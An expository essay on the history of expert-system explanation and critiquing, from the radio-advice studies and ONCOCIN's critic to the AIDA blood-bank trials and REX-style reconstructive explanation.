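A programmer who disagreed with a human adviser about replacing *setq* with *setf* would probably argue. The adviser might then find a better reason, withdraw the advice, or discover that the programmer wanted something else. From about 1980, several research groups studied conversations like this to find out what expert systems were missing.

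In *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982) worked from transcripts of a radio programme on which listeners phoned an expert for financial advice. They called the programme a "naturally occurring" expert system because callers with a problem were consulting a source of specialist knowledge. Unlike MYCIN's users, the callers could say whatever they liked.

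Pollack and colleagues described what each person in the calls wanted and how they tried to get it, and concluded that the calls were best seen as negotiations. As Karsenty and Brezillon (1995) summarise in *Cooperative problem solving and explanation*, people often phoned with an idea of what the solution would involve, or with constraints it had to satisfy. When the expert advised something different, a caller might want to know why it was better than the answer they had expected, or whether the expert had taken their constraints into account. According to Paris, the two sides also had to negotiate which problem they were solving.

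MYCIN's WHY command could not have served these callers. A program has to find out what the user had in mind before it can explain why its own advice is better.

Callers can also check that they have understood what the expert means. *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts* (1986), by Finin, Joshi and Webber, gives a short example but doesn't say where the exchange took place. An expert tells someone that, under the circumstances, there would be no objection to going back into "that" for another six months. The person asks whether this means rolling it over, which in finance usually means reinvesting money when a fixed term ends. The expert confirms that it does.

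The person's question tests their understanding by restating the advice in more familiar words, so the expert can correct any misunderstanding before the person commits any money. A rule trace doesn't allow this check, because the program receives no input about how the user interpreted the trace.

Pollack and colleagues wanted expert systems to let users direct the conversation, and to consider users' goals and expectations both when interpreting what they typed and when answering. The calls are good evidence that people direct the conversation when they can, but they do not show whether callers who argued ended up with better investments than those who simply took the advice.

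### Advisers who solved the wrong problem

In 1980, Alty and Coombs published two studies comparing better and worse face-to-face consultations between university computer users and an advisory service. Woods, who used the studies to argue against the computer consultant, describes the unsatisfactory sessions as strongly controlled by the adviser. The adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and offered a solution, with little indication of how they had reached it.

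These advisers usually solved the problem as the user presented it, but often that was only the immediate form of the user's underlying problem. For example, a researcher might ask how to get more storage for a large file. The adviser arranges it, and neither of them discovers that the researcher needed only one column of the data. Even an accurate and clear explanation of how to get more storage might not reveal the mistake.

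In the more successful sessions, an experienced computer user with a job to do consulted a specialist in the local system. They shared control while they worked out which facts mattered and used those facts to define the problem better, and each stepped outside their own field to do so.

Woods reports that unsatisfactory sessions tended to be under the adviser's control, but this does not show that sessions under the adviser's control tended to be unsatisfactory. If advisers controlled 80 sessions out of 100, and 20 of those were the only failures, three-quarters of the adviser-controlled sessions would still have gone well. The users in the better sessions were also more experienced. They may have taken a share of control because they already understood their problem, in which case giving a beginner the same share might achieve little.

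Still, better justifications cannot fix one failure found in the studies. XPLAIN could give good reasons for reducing a dose of digitalis, but it always started from the goal "administer digitalis".

### Explanations nobody asked for

Karsenty and Brezillon recorded an engineer and a draughtsman as they jointly designed mechanical parts in two aerospace projects. The engineer knew about materials and measurements, and the draughtsman about shapes and how components fit together. The researchers separated talk that advanced the design from talk that helped the other person understand or accept it. They counted the second kind as explanation, and it made up 31.5% of the words.

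Some of these explanations changed the design. In one exchange, the draughtsman objected to a proposal, using a measurement to show why it would cause trouble. The engineer replied that, because of the angle, a different component was in the way. The draughtsman accepted this and concluded that the bracket they had worried about no longer mattered. The engineer then proposed measuring the other component directly. Neither had this solution at the start, and they reached it because each could hear and correct the other's reasons.

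A typical expert system explains its answer after reaching it, so the explanation cannot improve the answer. Karsenty and Brezillon noted that very few researchers had tried to let users give explanations to the machine.

Their other study covered four meetings in which a designer presented a planned database for managing garment stocks to its future users. The designer gave an average of 25 explanations per meeting without being asked, and only three in reply to a question. (By these figures 89% were unprompted, although the paper gives 83%.) A program that explains only when the user types WHY would have left out most of these explanations.

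The designer gave unprompted explanations for only 64 of the 222 proposals (29%). Some explained what an item was for, such as an order number that would let the users retrieve everything in an order. Others dealt with a proposal that contradicted what the users had been led to expect. For example, the designer had earlier left out garment sizes because the machine would work them out, and now had to explain that in a few cases someone would need to enter them by hand. A third group supported claims the users might doubt, such as the claim that garment prices changed too often to be worth storing.

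Karsenty and Brezillon suggest that listeners check a proposal against *acceptance goals*, the conclusions they must be able to draw before agreeing to it. A future user must be able to conclude that the order number is useful, while another database designer would want to conclude that it doesn't duplicate something already stored. If either can't reach their conclusion, they need an explanation, and the user needs a different one from the designer.

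The designer never explained to the future users the reasoning behind the database's structure, such as why an employee's address was stored as one kind of data and not another. Database designers talked about structure a great deal when they discussed the same sort of plan among themselves, but the users wanted to know what the database would do for them. A complete record of the designer's reasoning, similar to a rule trace, would have answered the other designers' questions but few of the users'.

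Four meetings with one designer are a small sample, and people following a familiar procedure may explain much less. Karsenty and Brezillon cite research on fields such as aviation, where situations are predictable, language is restricted, and explanations are seldom needed. They had not built a program based on their own findings, and they doubted that any program could yet explain itself satisfactorily to a user with very different knowledge.

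### Repairing trouble

Lucy Suchman's work suggests that builders cannot anticipate every question and misunderstanding. She studied people struggling to follow a photocopier's instructions. Some got stuck because the machine's design rested on different assumptions from their own about what had happened so far and what they were trying to do. Finin and colleagues quote Suchman's view that successful communication is "not a product of the absence of trouble but of its repair". People plan for only some of what might go wrong, and sort out the rest together as it happens.

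Finin and colleagues reproduce a medical interview in which the physician has to do this. The patient mentions diarrhoea, and after several questions the physician asks what the patient means by it. The patient answers that it was not diarrhoea and tries to describe the sensation instead. An expert system that asked "does the patient have diarrhoea?" would have received a "yes" and carried on.

Finin and colleagues argued that a responsible person will not accept advice without being able to do four things:

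- **Get clarification.** A house buyer hears that the agreement of sale should have an "engineering inspection clause" and asks what that is.
- **Check their understanding.** The investor asks whether the advice amounts to rolling the money over.
- **Get a justification.** A taxpayer who has been advised to file as a single person asks why, being married. The adviser replies that they were not yet married in the tax year in question.
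- **Change the problem.** Someone asks what would happen if they postponed their wedding until 1 January.

The taxpayer's question shows why a justification has to fit the person asking. The taxpayer believes that married people do not file as single, and the adviser corrects the underlying assumption that current marital status determines filing status. A trace of the tax rules might contain the relevant date, but the taxpayer would have to recognise which line mattered.

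A request to change the problem is the hardest for the program to handle, because it has to replace one fact, work out which conclusions depended on it and leave the rest alone. Someone planning a wedding may find the new answer more useful than any explanation of the original one.

Finin and colleagues also wanted programs to correct users' misconceptions and avoid creating new ones. They concentrated on these abilities, as well as on defining terms and restating users' questions, and left justification to other researchers.

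### How one program answered "huh?"

Johanna Moore and William Swartout assumed that some explanations would fail, so they built an explanation facility that used the user's response to determine what to explain next. They called this approach reactive. The facility was part of the Explainable Expert Systems project, and Paris describes its use in the Program Enhancement Advisor.

Earlier facilities filled in templates, so they had no record of what a sentence was supposed to achieve. The reactive explainer starts from a *discourse goal*, an intended change in the user, such as coming to know what a term means. It searches a library for a strategy that will achieve the goal, uses that strategy to break the goal into smaller ones, and repeats the process until it reaches something it can put into a sentence. It then stores the whole *text plan*, including the strategies it could have used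 instead and any assumptions about what the user knows.

In Paris's example, the user has asked for help in making a Lisp program easier to maintain, and the Advisor recommends replacing *setq* with *setf*. The conversation continues as follows:

1. **The recommendation.** The goal is for the user to want to make the replacement. The strategy has one essential part, which is to recommend it, and two optional parts, which are to persuade the user and to make sure they know how to do it. The program prints only the recommendation.
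2. **The user types "why?"** The program now takes up the goal of persuading the user. One way to do that is to connect the replacement to something the user already wants. The record of how the Advisor was built contains six goals that the replacement serves, from applying that particular change up to enhancing the program in general. The user is known to share two of them, enhancing the program and making it easier to maintain. The program picks the more specific one and explains that the replacement makes the program easier to maintain.
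3. **The user types "why?" again.** MYCIN would have moved up a level and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability. Most people would mean something else, namely why this replacement improves it. The program finds in the text plan that this was its most recent statement, and answers that *setf* has a more general use. It can assign a value to any "generalized variable".
4. **The user asks what a generalized variable is.** The program gives a definition, as a storage location that can be named by any "accessor function".
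5. **The user types "huh?"** The text plan shows that the goal was for the user to understand the term and that the strategy was to define it. The program therefore tries a different strategy and gives two examples, the *car* and *cdr* of a *cons*, which are the two halves of a basic Lisp data structure.

The program does not rely on having an accurate picture of the user. In the second step, it could have chosen one of the other four goals, but it would have recorded the assumption that the user shared that goal. It gives priority to choices that need no such assumptions.

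The answer to "huh?" is cleverly chosen but might not work. It still describes the two examples as named by "accessor functions", so a user puzzled by that phrase in the definition would still be puzzled. "Huh?" can also mean that the user sees no point in the definition or doesn't believe it. The program always treats "huh?" as a sign that its last explanation was unclear, and tries another way of achieving the same goal. If the difficulty was something else, the user has to ask a more precise question.

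Paris reports that the program actually produced this conversation, but gives no test of whether such conversations helped programmers. The conversation also falls short of the negotiation on the radio. The engineer and the draughtsman could each change the other's mind, whereas the user here can ask for as many explanations as they like but has no way to persuade the Advisor that general constructs are harder to maintain.

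### From human conversation to machine design

People may want different things from a machine than from each other. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, agreed with the researchers who treated explanation as something the two sides negotiate, but found an inconsistency in the evidence. Explanation ran through the entire conversation in studies of people talking to each other, but it was rare in studies of people using computers, even when a hidden person played the part of the computer.

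Gilbert offers three possible reasons why users might not ask computers for explanations. First, computers have no reputation for explaining things helpfully. Second, talking to a computer is an unusual social situation, which may lead people to give it commands instead of asking for reasons. Third, most programs of the time could not give useful explanations. The experiments with a hidden person count somewhat against the third reason, unless that person gave the sort of answers a computer would.

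The evidence Gilbert reviews does not settle whether reputation or the social situation is the main cause. If it is reputation, users should ask for more as programs improve, and the studies of human conversation are a reasonable guide to what they will ask for. If it is the social situation, people might keep asking a machine for less than they would ask a person.

It does suggest that counting requests for explanations is a poor way to measure the need for them. Gilbert argues that people usually want an explanation only after trying and failing to explain the answer to themselves. Someone who has found a plausible but mistaken explanation will not ask. The taxpayer might have assumed that filing as single was cheaper, and used the same status the following year.

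Unlike an expert system, the radio expert is also speaking to an audience, who may need things spelled out that the caller already knows. Karsenty and Brezillon say that partners such as the engineer and the draughtsman explain so much without being asked partly because each depends on the other's work. A program does not depend on its user in this way, so its builders have to decide when it should volunteer an explanation.

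None of these studies shows that a machine must hold conversations as people do. Finin and colleagues thought only natural language was rich enough at the time, but they accepted that designers might build some of the same abilities into a more formal system. Moore and Swartout themselves later proposed pointing as a way into an explanation dialogue. A tax program could let the user change the wedding date in a box and show the two results side by side.

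The case for letting users redefine the problem is stronger than the case for imitating conversation. An adviser who misunderstands the problem will give the wrong answer whether the user talks, types or chooses from a menu, and often only the user can notice the misunderstanding.

### What fluent conversation can supply

Finin and colleagues warned builders not to expect a language interface to provide these abilities by itself. Without support from the underlying system, they wrote, the "syntactic sugar" of a friendly interface would turn out to be "syntactic arsenic". In many cases, builders would have to adapt the reasoning system and its knowledge base, or preferably design them from the start, to provide that support.

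One of their examples is TEXT, a program that defined terms from a naval database and could arrange its answers in an order that people use when they define things. When asked what an aircraft carrier is, TEXT correctly began by calling it a surface ship, and compared its length and displacement with those of other ships. It then reported that all the carriers in the database had "REMARKS of 0" and that their hull numbers begin with CV, but did not mention that aircraft take off from them. The order of the answer was sensible, but most of the content came from whatever fields the database happened to have.

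The division of labour looks like this for some of the requests described so far:

| What the user does | What a fluent interface can supply | What has to come from the reasoning system |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what "stable" kidney function means | A definition in ordinary words | The meaning the program used, including whether abnormal but unchanging function counts |
| Restates the advice to check it | Recognition that the user wants confirmation | The advice itself, in a form the program can compare with the restatement |
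| Asks why a married person should file as single | A short, well-ordered reason | The rule and the date that produced the answer |
| Asks what would change if the wedding were later | Recognition that this is a new version of the problem | A way to change the date and work out the consequences |
| Types "huh?" | A different wording | A record of what the last explanation was for, and another way to achieve it |

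The right-hand column is easy to overlook when the conversation goes smoothly. Suppose the investor had misunderstood the advice and asked whether it meant selling. A fluent interface with no access to the advice might still reply "right", and the investor would leave more confident in the misunderstanding.

A chat interface built on a language model is very good at what the middle column lists. It accepts almost any wording, rephrases as often as the user likes and can handle a reply of "huh?". If the interface passes a tax question to a separate calculator, the older division still applies, and the interface must run the calculator again when the wedding date changes.

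The two columns are harder to separate when the language model itself gives the advice. If the householder with the damp wall mentions that a gutter was repaired last week, the three-rule program cannot use that fact, even if its interface acknowledges it. A language model can take the repair into account and revise its advice, which is much closer to what the radio callers had. But it generates its explanation of the new advice in the same way as the advice, so a smooth, responsive conversation is not evidence that the gutter repair changed its answer.

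## ONCOCIN and other critics: responding to the user's own plan

The expert on the radio programme had to find out what solution a caller already had in mind. A critiquing system, or critic, doesn't have to, because the user proposes a solution first. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) treats this as the distinctive feature of such programs. An expert system takes a problem and returns a solution, whereas a critic takes the problem and the user's solution and returns comments.

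The program therefore has less to explain. MYCIN could only justify its own conclusions, including those the physician already agreed with. A critic can limit its explanations to the points where its assessment differs from the physician's.

Critics find disagreements in one of two ways. A *differential* critic works out its own solution and compares it with the user's. An *analytical* critic checks the user's solution for known faults, and may be unable to solve the problem itself. Suppose the householder with the damp wall plans to install a barrier against ground water, but the damp patch is two metres up. An analytical critic could flag the plan using only the rule that ground water seldom rises above a metre, without identifying the source of the damp.

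### ONCOCIN stops going first

ONCOCIN was the Stanford group's successor to MYCIN, designed for a cancer clinic whose patients were in chemotherapy trials. Each trial had a protocol, a document that specified the drugs and doses and when to change them. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the MYCIN history, the program had been in limited use at Stanford since May 1981.

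ONCOCIN's designers set out to remove the practical obstacles that kept MYCIN off the wards. Physicians entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. They could enter items in any order and leave most of them blank. A session took five to seven minutes. Meanwhile a second program, the Reasoner, worked out a treatment, which was usually ready by the time the physician finished typing. The physician then accepted or changed it.

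The physician controlled the data, but the machine still proposed a plan first. Woods quotes Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe as writing that "excellent decision making performance does not guarantee user acceptance." They reported in 1983 that physicians' most common complaint was having to override the machine's plan. Often the physician's own plan differed only slightly, perhaps in the dose of one drug, but the physician still had to correct the machine.

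Langlotz and Shortliffe changed ONCOCIN so that the physician entered a treatment first, and the system then compared it with its own and explained the significant differences. This needed little new medical reasoning because the Reasoner already produced a plan for every visit.

The program compared the plans level by level, from general decisions down to details. An invented protocol with two drugs shows why this helps. The protocol halves the dose of drug B if the patient's platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, fall below 100,000. Today's count is 80,000. In this example, the critic ignores dose differences of less than 10%.

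| Level | Physician's plan | Program's plan | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat today or wait? | Treat | Treat | None |
| Which combination? | A and B | A and B | None |
| Dose of A | 100 mg | 98 mg | None, because the difference is about 2% |
| Dose of B | 50 mg | 25 mg | The platelet count is 80,000, and the protocol halves B below 100,000 |

The physician reads one comment instead of an account of the whole plan. The comment also identifies the fact behind the disagreement, which the physician may know is out of date. If a sample taken this morning shows that the platelets have recovered, the physician has a reason to keep the full dose.

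Now suppose the program would have postponed treatment. Its plan then contains no doses for today, so both of the physician's doses differ from it. Comparing the plans drug by drug would produce two objections that miss the main disagreement, whereas starting at the top of the plan produces one objection, about whether to treat today.

The comparison selects what to explain but doesn't improve the explanation. The comment about drug B only restates a rule. If nobody has recorded that the drug suppresses platelet production and could cause bleeding, the critic cannot include that in its comment, just as MYCIN could not explain the link between tetracycline and teeth.

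### What changing the order can gain

Having the machine respond after the user does not automatically make the pair more accurate. In the earlier example, the machine is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the user in 60. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 48 cases, only the machine is right in 32, only the user is right in 12, and both are wrong in 8.

Suppose the user accepts 90% of the critic's correct objections and 20% of its mistaken ones. The total is 48 + 28.8 + 9.6 = 86.4 correct results, the same as the good judge achieved when the machine went first. Any improvement has to come from the user judging better, which is plausible because they have already worked through the case and can compare the objection with their own analysis.

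The user also has fewer of the machine's answers to judge, because the critic produces an objection only in 44 cases, plus any of the 8 in which the user and the machine make different mistakes. However, the user has to solve all 100 problems. This adds little work for a cancer specialist, who would have planned the treatment anyway, but it removes most of the labour-saving that might have led someone to buy the machine.

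A critic will not flag a mistake that it shares with the user. A lack of objections from an analytical critic is even weaker evidence that a plan is sound. For example, the ground water critic would not object if the householder planned to repaint a damp patch half a metre up, however bad the idea.

### ATTENDING and the trade-offs in an anaesthetic

Comparing plans works best when there is an agreed standard, such as ONCOCIN's protocols. Anaesthetists often have several acceptable ways to proceed, so a program that flagged every departure from its preferred plan would criticise many sound ones. Perry Miller designed ATTENDING to critique an anaesthetist's plan by discussing its risks. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Miller contrasts this with programs that imitate a physician's decisions, which in practice try to tell physicians how to do their job.

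In an illustrative case (not one of Miller's), a patient with asthma needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. The anaesthetist plans to put the patient to sleep quickly and insert a breathing tube at once, which helps to keep stomach contents out of the lungs. But inserting the tube while the anaesthesia is still light can set off a severe tightening of the airways. Deepening the anaesthesia through a mask first would make that less likely but leave the lungs unprotected for longer.

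A useful critique would describe both dangers and how each choice shifts the balance between them. The anaesthetist, who can ask when the patient ate and how bad the asthma is, would then decide. Describing the trade-off improves on MYCIN's certainty factors, which mixed likelihood and harm in one number, because a physician can accept the program's account of the risks and still weigh them differently.

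Miller thought this approach had potential social, medical and medicolegal advantages. The medicolegal advantage follows fairly naturally from leaving the decision with the person who will answer for it. This eases the responsibility-authority double bind but may not remove it, because a physician who overrules a written objection that turns out to be right could be in a worse position than one who never received it.

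ATTENDING was used experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists, who have to form and defend plans anyway. This does not show whether a critic would help experienced physicians make safer decisions.

### Testing a critic on blood samples

The best evidence that a critic can prevent errors comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose antigens (surface markers) are known and looks for reactions.

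A common shortcut is to rule antibodies out. If a cell carrying antigen E doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibody against E. But a weak antibody may fail to react, and a technologist who has ruled it out may never reconsider it. In *An empirical evaluation of the performance of antibody identification tasks*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (1991) studied how technologists and students identified antibodies. They concluded from four studies that it was important to collect converging evidence, or several kinds of evidence for the same answer, because the usual shortcuts are fallible.

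An expert system could do the ruling out itself, or it could watch the technologist do it and object to mistakes. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a study from the 1990s that the journal later put online, compared these two roles in a pilot with 32 certified technologists. One design completed subtasks when the technologist asked, and the other critiqued technologists as they did the work themselves. The design that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the one that critiqued.

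The pilot had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether the automated version was worse than no help. In a second experiment, reported in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of technologists, one with a critiquing expert system and one without decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed fewer cases. If the critic had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance fewer than five times in a million.

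That is strong evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Across the two experiments, technologists did better with a critic than with no aid or with a program that took over parts of the job, which supports a more specific claim than that computers help.

It is harder to tell what happens when a case goes beyond the machine's knowledge, the problem that the pilot's title calls brittleness. A result pooled over four cases cannot show this, because large gains on cases the machine understands could hide a loss on one it does not. Still, there is reason to expect critics to fail less badly. Suppose the program wrongly rules out a weak antibody. If the program makes the exclusions itself, the technologist receives a shortened list and may never think about the missing antibody. A critic objects only after the technologist has decided to keep the antibody on the list,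 so the technologist may give in but at least knows there is a decision to make.

Routine work is also easier than test cases. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (2020) reviewed 1,057 workups over a year and found 41 departures from protocol but no wrong identifications. (With that many workups, the true rate of wrong identifications could still be as high as about one in 350.) In experiments, both students and working technologists sometimes missed or misidentified an antibody. A critic that greatly reduces errors on difficult cases might therefore prevent very few errors in an ordinary year, though even one wrong transfusion can be fatal.

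The researchers later adapted AIDA for teaching because, according to *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* (2020), many students and laboratory staff had serious difficulty with weak antibodies and with several antibodies at once.

### No plan, too late, too often

A critic is little use to someone who has no plan. The householder with the damp wall may have no idea what to do, and asking for a proposal would only produce a guess for the program to correct, so it would be quicker to give the advice first. Even users who have a plan may resent typing it in. HyperCritic, described in van der Lei's 1991 thesis, spared physicians this step by taking their decisions from computerised medical records, but it could comment only on what those records contained. It had separate checks for how the physician prepared for a treatment, selected it, monitored it and responded to events.

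Timing is also a problem. Among the weaknesses that researchers had found in people at work, Woods listed fixation, which is settling on one explanation and no longer considering others. He asked whether a machine that offered its own solution would widen the search or narrow it further. A critic doesn't suggest the first idea, but if it waits for a finished plan, it comments when the user is most committed. The antibody critic commented while technologists were still working, so they could correct a bad step before building on it.

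Commenting early is harder for the program because a partial plan can look wrong only because the rest is missing. *Critiquing* describes the most urgent form of this problem in TraumAID, which helps physicians manage severe injuries. Like ONCOCIN, TraumAID began as an expert system that made its own recommendations before researchers turned to critiquing. A physician treating severe injuries pursues several goals at once, and a program that mistakes one goal for another will object to the wrong thing. But if the program waits until the goal is clear, someone may already have carried out the order.

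When a person reviews a language-model agent's plan, the roles are reversed, but the reviewer must also choose between interrupting early and objecting late.

Users also stop reading a critic that objects too often. Irandoust observes that people can experience a critic as supporting their work or interfering with it, and which they experience may depend largely on how many of its objections are useful. If a critic checked the 1,057 routine workups, caught all 41 procedural errors, and wrongly objected to 5% of the rest, it would raise about 51 false objections. A technologist who assumed that each objection was mistaken would then be right more often than not.

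Raising the threshold for an objection reduces trivial comments but causes the critic to miss more differences that matter. In the invented chemotherapy protocol, the critic ignores any dose within 10% of its own. A physician who prescribed 8% too little at each of six visits would never see a comment, and the patient would have missed almost half of one full dose.

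## REX: an explanation built separately from the reasoning

ONCOCIN's critic was more selective about what it explained, but its comments still came from the rules behind its own plan. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Michael Wick and William Thompson (1989) argued that an explainer should be free to depart from the expert system's rules. They thought existing explanations were little more than traces, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. In their view, an effective explanation often has to reorganise the system's steps substantially and add further knowledge of the subject. Explanation then becomes a separate problem, which another program can solve once the expert system has its answer.

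A rule trace treats the *line of reasoning* (the steps by which the system reached its answer) and the *line of explanation* (the steps the user reads) as one. In a *reconstructive explanation*, a separate process works out the line of explanation using its own knowledge, so the two lines may differ.

Teachers do something similar, as in Southwick's example of centrifugal force, which children learn as the reason for things they can see and feel. A physicist knows that it is not a true force, but the explanation is useful and close to how children already think. Southwick also points out that expert systems generally search their knowledge exhaustively, while people jump to a hypothesis from incomplete information. One remedy was to keep two bodies of knowledge, an efficient one for reasoning and one built from the user's concepts for explaining. Weiner's BLAH had partly done this in 1980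 by dividing its knowledge into a system's view and a user's view.

### From clues to a causal story

Wick and Thompson put their idea into practice in a prototype called REX, which worked alongside an existing expert system. Lacave and Diez describe its stages:

1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which clues to pass on.
3. The explainer searches its own knowledge for concepts that justify those clues.
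4. Another module turns the result into English.

The explainer's knowledge resembles a textbook on the subject. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) describes it as mainly causal and completely separate from the knowledge the expert system uses. The explainer looks for a path through its own knowledge from the data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached.

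Suppose the damp-wall program is given three facts: the patch gets worse after rain, the mortar crumbles, and the patch is a metre and a half above the floor. The program concludes that rain is coming through the wall. A REX-style explainer receives these facts and the conclusion. Its textbook knowledge might include that crumbling mortar leaves gaps, that rain soaks through gaps, and that ground water seldom climbs above a metre. It links these into a path from the facts to the conclusion.

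| Rule trace | Reconstructed explanation |
|---|---|
| The mortar crumbles, so the outside wall is in poor condition (0.8). | Crumbling mortar leaves gaps between the bricks. |
| The patch gets worse after rain and the wall is in poor condition, so rain is coming through (0.56). | Rain soaks in through the gaps and reaches the inside of the wall, which is why the patch gets worse after rain. |
| The patch is more than a metre above the floor, so rain is coming through (total now 0.74). | Ground water is an unlikely cause, because it seldom rises above a metre and this patch is higher. |

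The right-hand column is much easier for a householder to follow. It runs from cause to effect, while the program started from a goal and worked backwards. But the gaps, the soaking and the ground water appear in none of the program's three rules. The column also leaves out the certainty factors, so the householder no longer learns that the program's conclusion was not certain.

XPLAIN would have given similar reasons only if its automatic programmer had used the facts about mortar and ground water to write the program. REX's explainer could produce the same account even for a program whose builder knew nothing about ground water.

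### The case for separating them

A builder who wants good traces has to write rules that people can read. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, suggests that reconstruction may reduce this burden. If a system's strategy is too complicated for its users, the explainer can substitute a way of reaching the same answer that is easier to understand, so the builder can choose whichever strategy solves problems best.

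REX also lets builders keep their existing expert systems unchanged. Barzilay and colleagues observe that developers had been slow to adopt the Explainable Expert Systems approach, which required them to write down their knowledge in a more abstract form. That extra work had no obvious benefit for the program's main job, reasoning. With REX, someone still has to write the textbook knowledge, and Barzilay and colleagues object that the explainer repeats much of the reasoning by looking for its own causal chains.

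Wick also argues that human experts work this way. Citing research by Ericsson and Simon on what people can report about their own thinking, he writes that experts often cannot recall in detail how they solved a problem. When someone asks, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. MYCIN's experts had explained their rules to Clancey in much the same way.

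Other researchers only gradually accepted that explanation was a task on the same level as solving the problem. Wick recalls heated discussions about the idea at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but says most participants at a 1993 workshop supported it. He advocated the idea himself, so his account may favor it, but he also conceded that serious questions remained open.

### A good explanation of a badly reached answer

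An explainer with its own knowledge can produce a convincing justification for an answer that the expert system reached on bad grounds.

The reversed version of the damp program's Rule 3 treats a patch *less* than a metre above the floor as evidence of rain coming through the wall. A householder might have a patch half a metre up that gets worse after rain, but the mortar is sound. The program cannot establish that the wall is in poor condition, so Rule 1 fails. The reversed Rule 3 applies, and the program concludes from that rule alone that rain is coming through.

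The explainer now has to connect the facts to that conclusion. It has textbook knowledge that wind-driven rain can soak through brick even where the mortar is sound, and that this kind of damp gets worse after rain. It therefore reports that driving rain is probably soaking through the wall, which would explain why the patch gets worse in wet weather. The general statements about walls are true, but the program used none of them to reach its conclusion. The householder pays to have the outside wall treated, but water keeps rising from the ground.

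A surveyor could have spotted the reversed rule in a trace, but not in the reconstruction, which omits the rule.

The harm can occur even when the answer is right. If rain happened to be the cause, the householder would trust a program that was right by luck. Kühn and Birk (1993) state this part of the objection well in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, although they go on to defend reconstruction. They ask what use a convincing explanation is if nothing guarantees that the program applied the knowledge it displays, or will apply it to similar problems.

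According to Wick, the 1993 workshop concluded that reconstruction could answer "what if" and "why not" questions for some users without access to the expert system's method. Suppose the householder asks what difference it would make if the patch were two metres up. The explainer would correctly reply that rain would be a more likely cause, but the faulty program would have found no evidence of rain. The reply is true of walls but false of the program, so it would mislead someone who wants to know when to trust the program.

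This is why Moore and Paris put fidelity first among their requirements. An explainer that may depart freely from the program's reasoning cannot meet it, however well it meets the others.

### Human experts as a defence

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that people don't refuse to consult physicians just because physicians reconstruct their reasons afterwards. This is a fair answer to the objection that only a complete record counts as an explanation. It is a weaker answer to the example of the reversed rule, because people sometimes mislead their listeners by giving sincere and plausible reasons for decisions they reached in other ways.

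Listeners also have some protection when the explainer is a person, because hesitation can reveal a reconstruction, as it did with MYCIN's experts. A program prints a strained reconstruction as fluently as a sound one. A physician can also change their mind while explaining, which is impossible for an explainer that starts from a fixed conclusion and looks for a path to it. Wick mentions the common experience of noticing something one had missed while describing a problem to someone, and he hoped that expert systems might eventually revise their reasoning in the same way.

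### How tightly to tie the explanation to the reasoning

Kühn and Birk report that REX could tie its explanation more or less closely to the record of how the system reached its solution, so that it could serve different audiences. The filter that selects the clues is a natural place to control this, because the explanation has to account for every clue the filter lets through.

In the case of the reversed rule, a loose filter might pass on only the householder's answers and the conclusion, leaving the explainer free to build its account around driving rain. A tighter filter would add the clue that the program relied on the height of the patch. The explainer would then have to connect a low patch to rain, but it would find no path because its textbook knowledge links a low patch to ground water. If it reports this failure, the householder learns that the program's main reason has no support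 in the textbook, which is a more useful warning than the trace would have given. The tightest filter would pass on the rule itself, and the result would be a trace with comments.

A tightly coupled explainer can therefore reveal faults that only experts would see in a trace. But the designers have to let it fail. If they want an explanation for every answer, they will be tempted to loosen the filter whenever the explainer can't produce one, and those are the cases in which the user most needs to know that something may be wrong.

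Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, took a position between the trace and free reconstruction. They accepted that an explanation need not reflect all of the reasoning, but thought it should give at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and how the system searched for an answer. They also saw no need for an explainer that could solve the original problem by itself. They preferred to have builders add a "because" to the "if" and "then" of a rule. This takes less work than building a separate explainer, but the "because" is the kind of note MYCIN's builders could already attach to a rule, and it can become outdated in the same way.

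Barzilay and colleagues kept the explanation's vocabulary separate but had the expert system fill in the content. Their example is the Security Assistant, which recommends ways to protect computer systems. It reasons with complicated relations. One connects a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and other damage that would cancel the defence. People explaining security to non-experts simply say that a defence prevents some damage. The designers used a small collection of such explanations to draw up a second, simpler set of concepts, which the Security Assistant fills in for the case at hand as it reasons.

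The resulting text explains that certain access controls at one military site prevent an illegal login, which could otherwise lead to illegal access, then to changes in a data file, and finally to someone substituting false data. Each link comes from the system's own reasoning, although the text reads much like a reconstruction. If the system had reasoned wrongly about the illegal login, the mistake would probably appear in the text. The designers still decide which details to leave out, such as the damage that would cancel a defence, and a fault in those details could go unseen.

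### A lathe planner that can argue against itself

Kühn and Birk separated explanation from reasoning entirely. Their tool, RIETO, explains production plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal while a tool cuts it to shape. A plan specifies each cut, including its tool, speed and depth. RIETO ignores how the planning program arrived at these values, so it could explain a plan written by a person just as well.

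When a user asks why a setting has a certain value, RIETO searches a collection of rules and recommendations from textbooks, past cases and experts. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds every recommendation about that setting, including those that favour a different value.
2. It keeps the ones that apply to this job.
3. It keeps the ones that agree with the plan. If a recommendation limits both the speed and the feed (how far the tool advances with each turn), the plan must respect both limits, even if the user asked only about speed.
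4. It presents the one that fits the case most closely.

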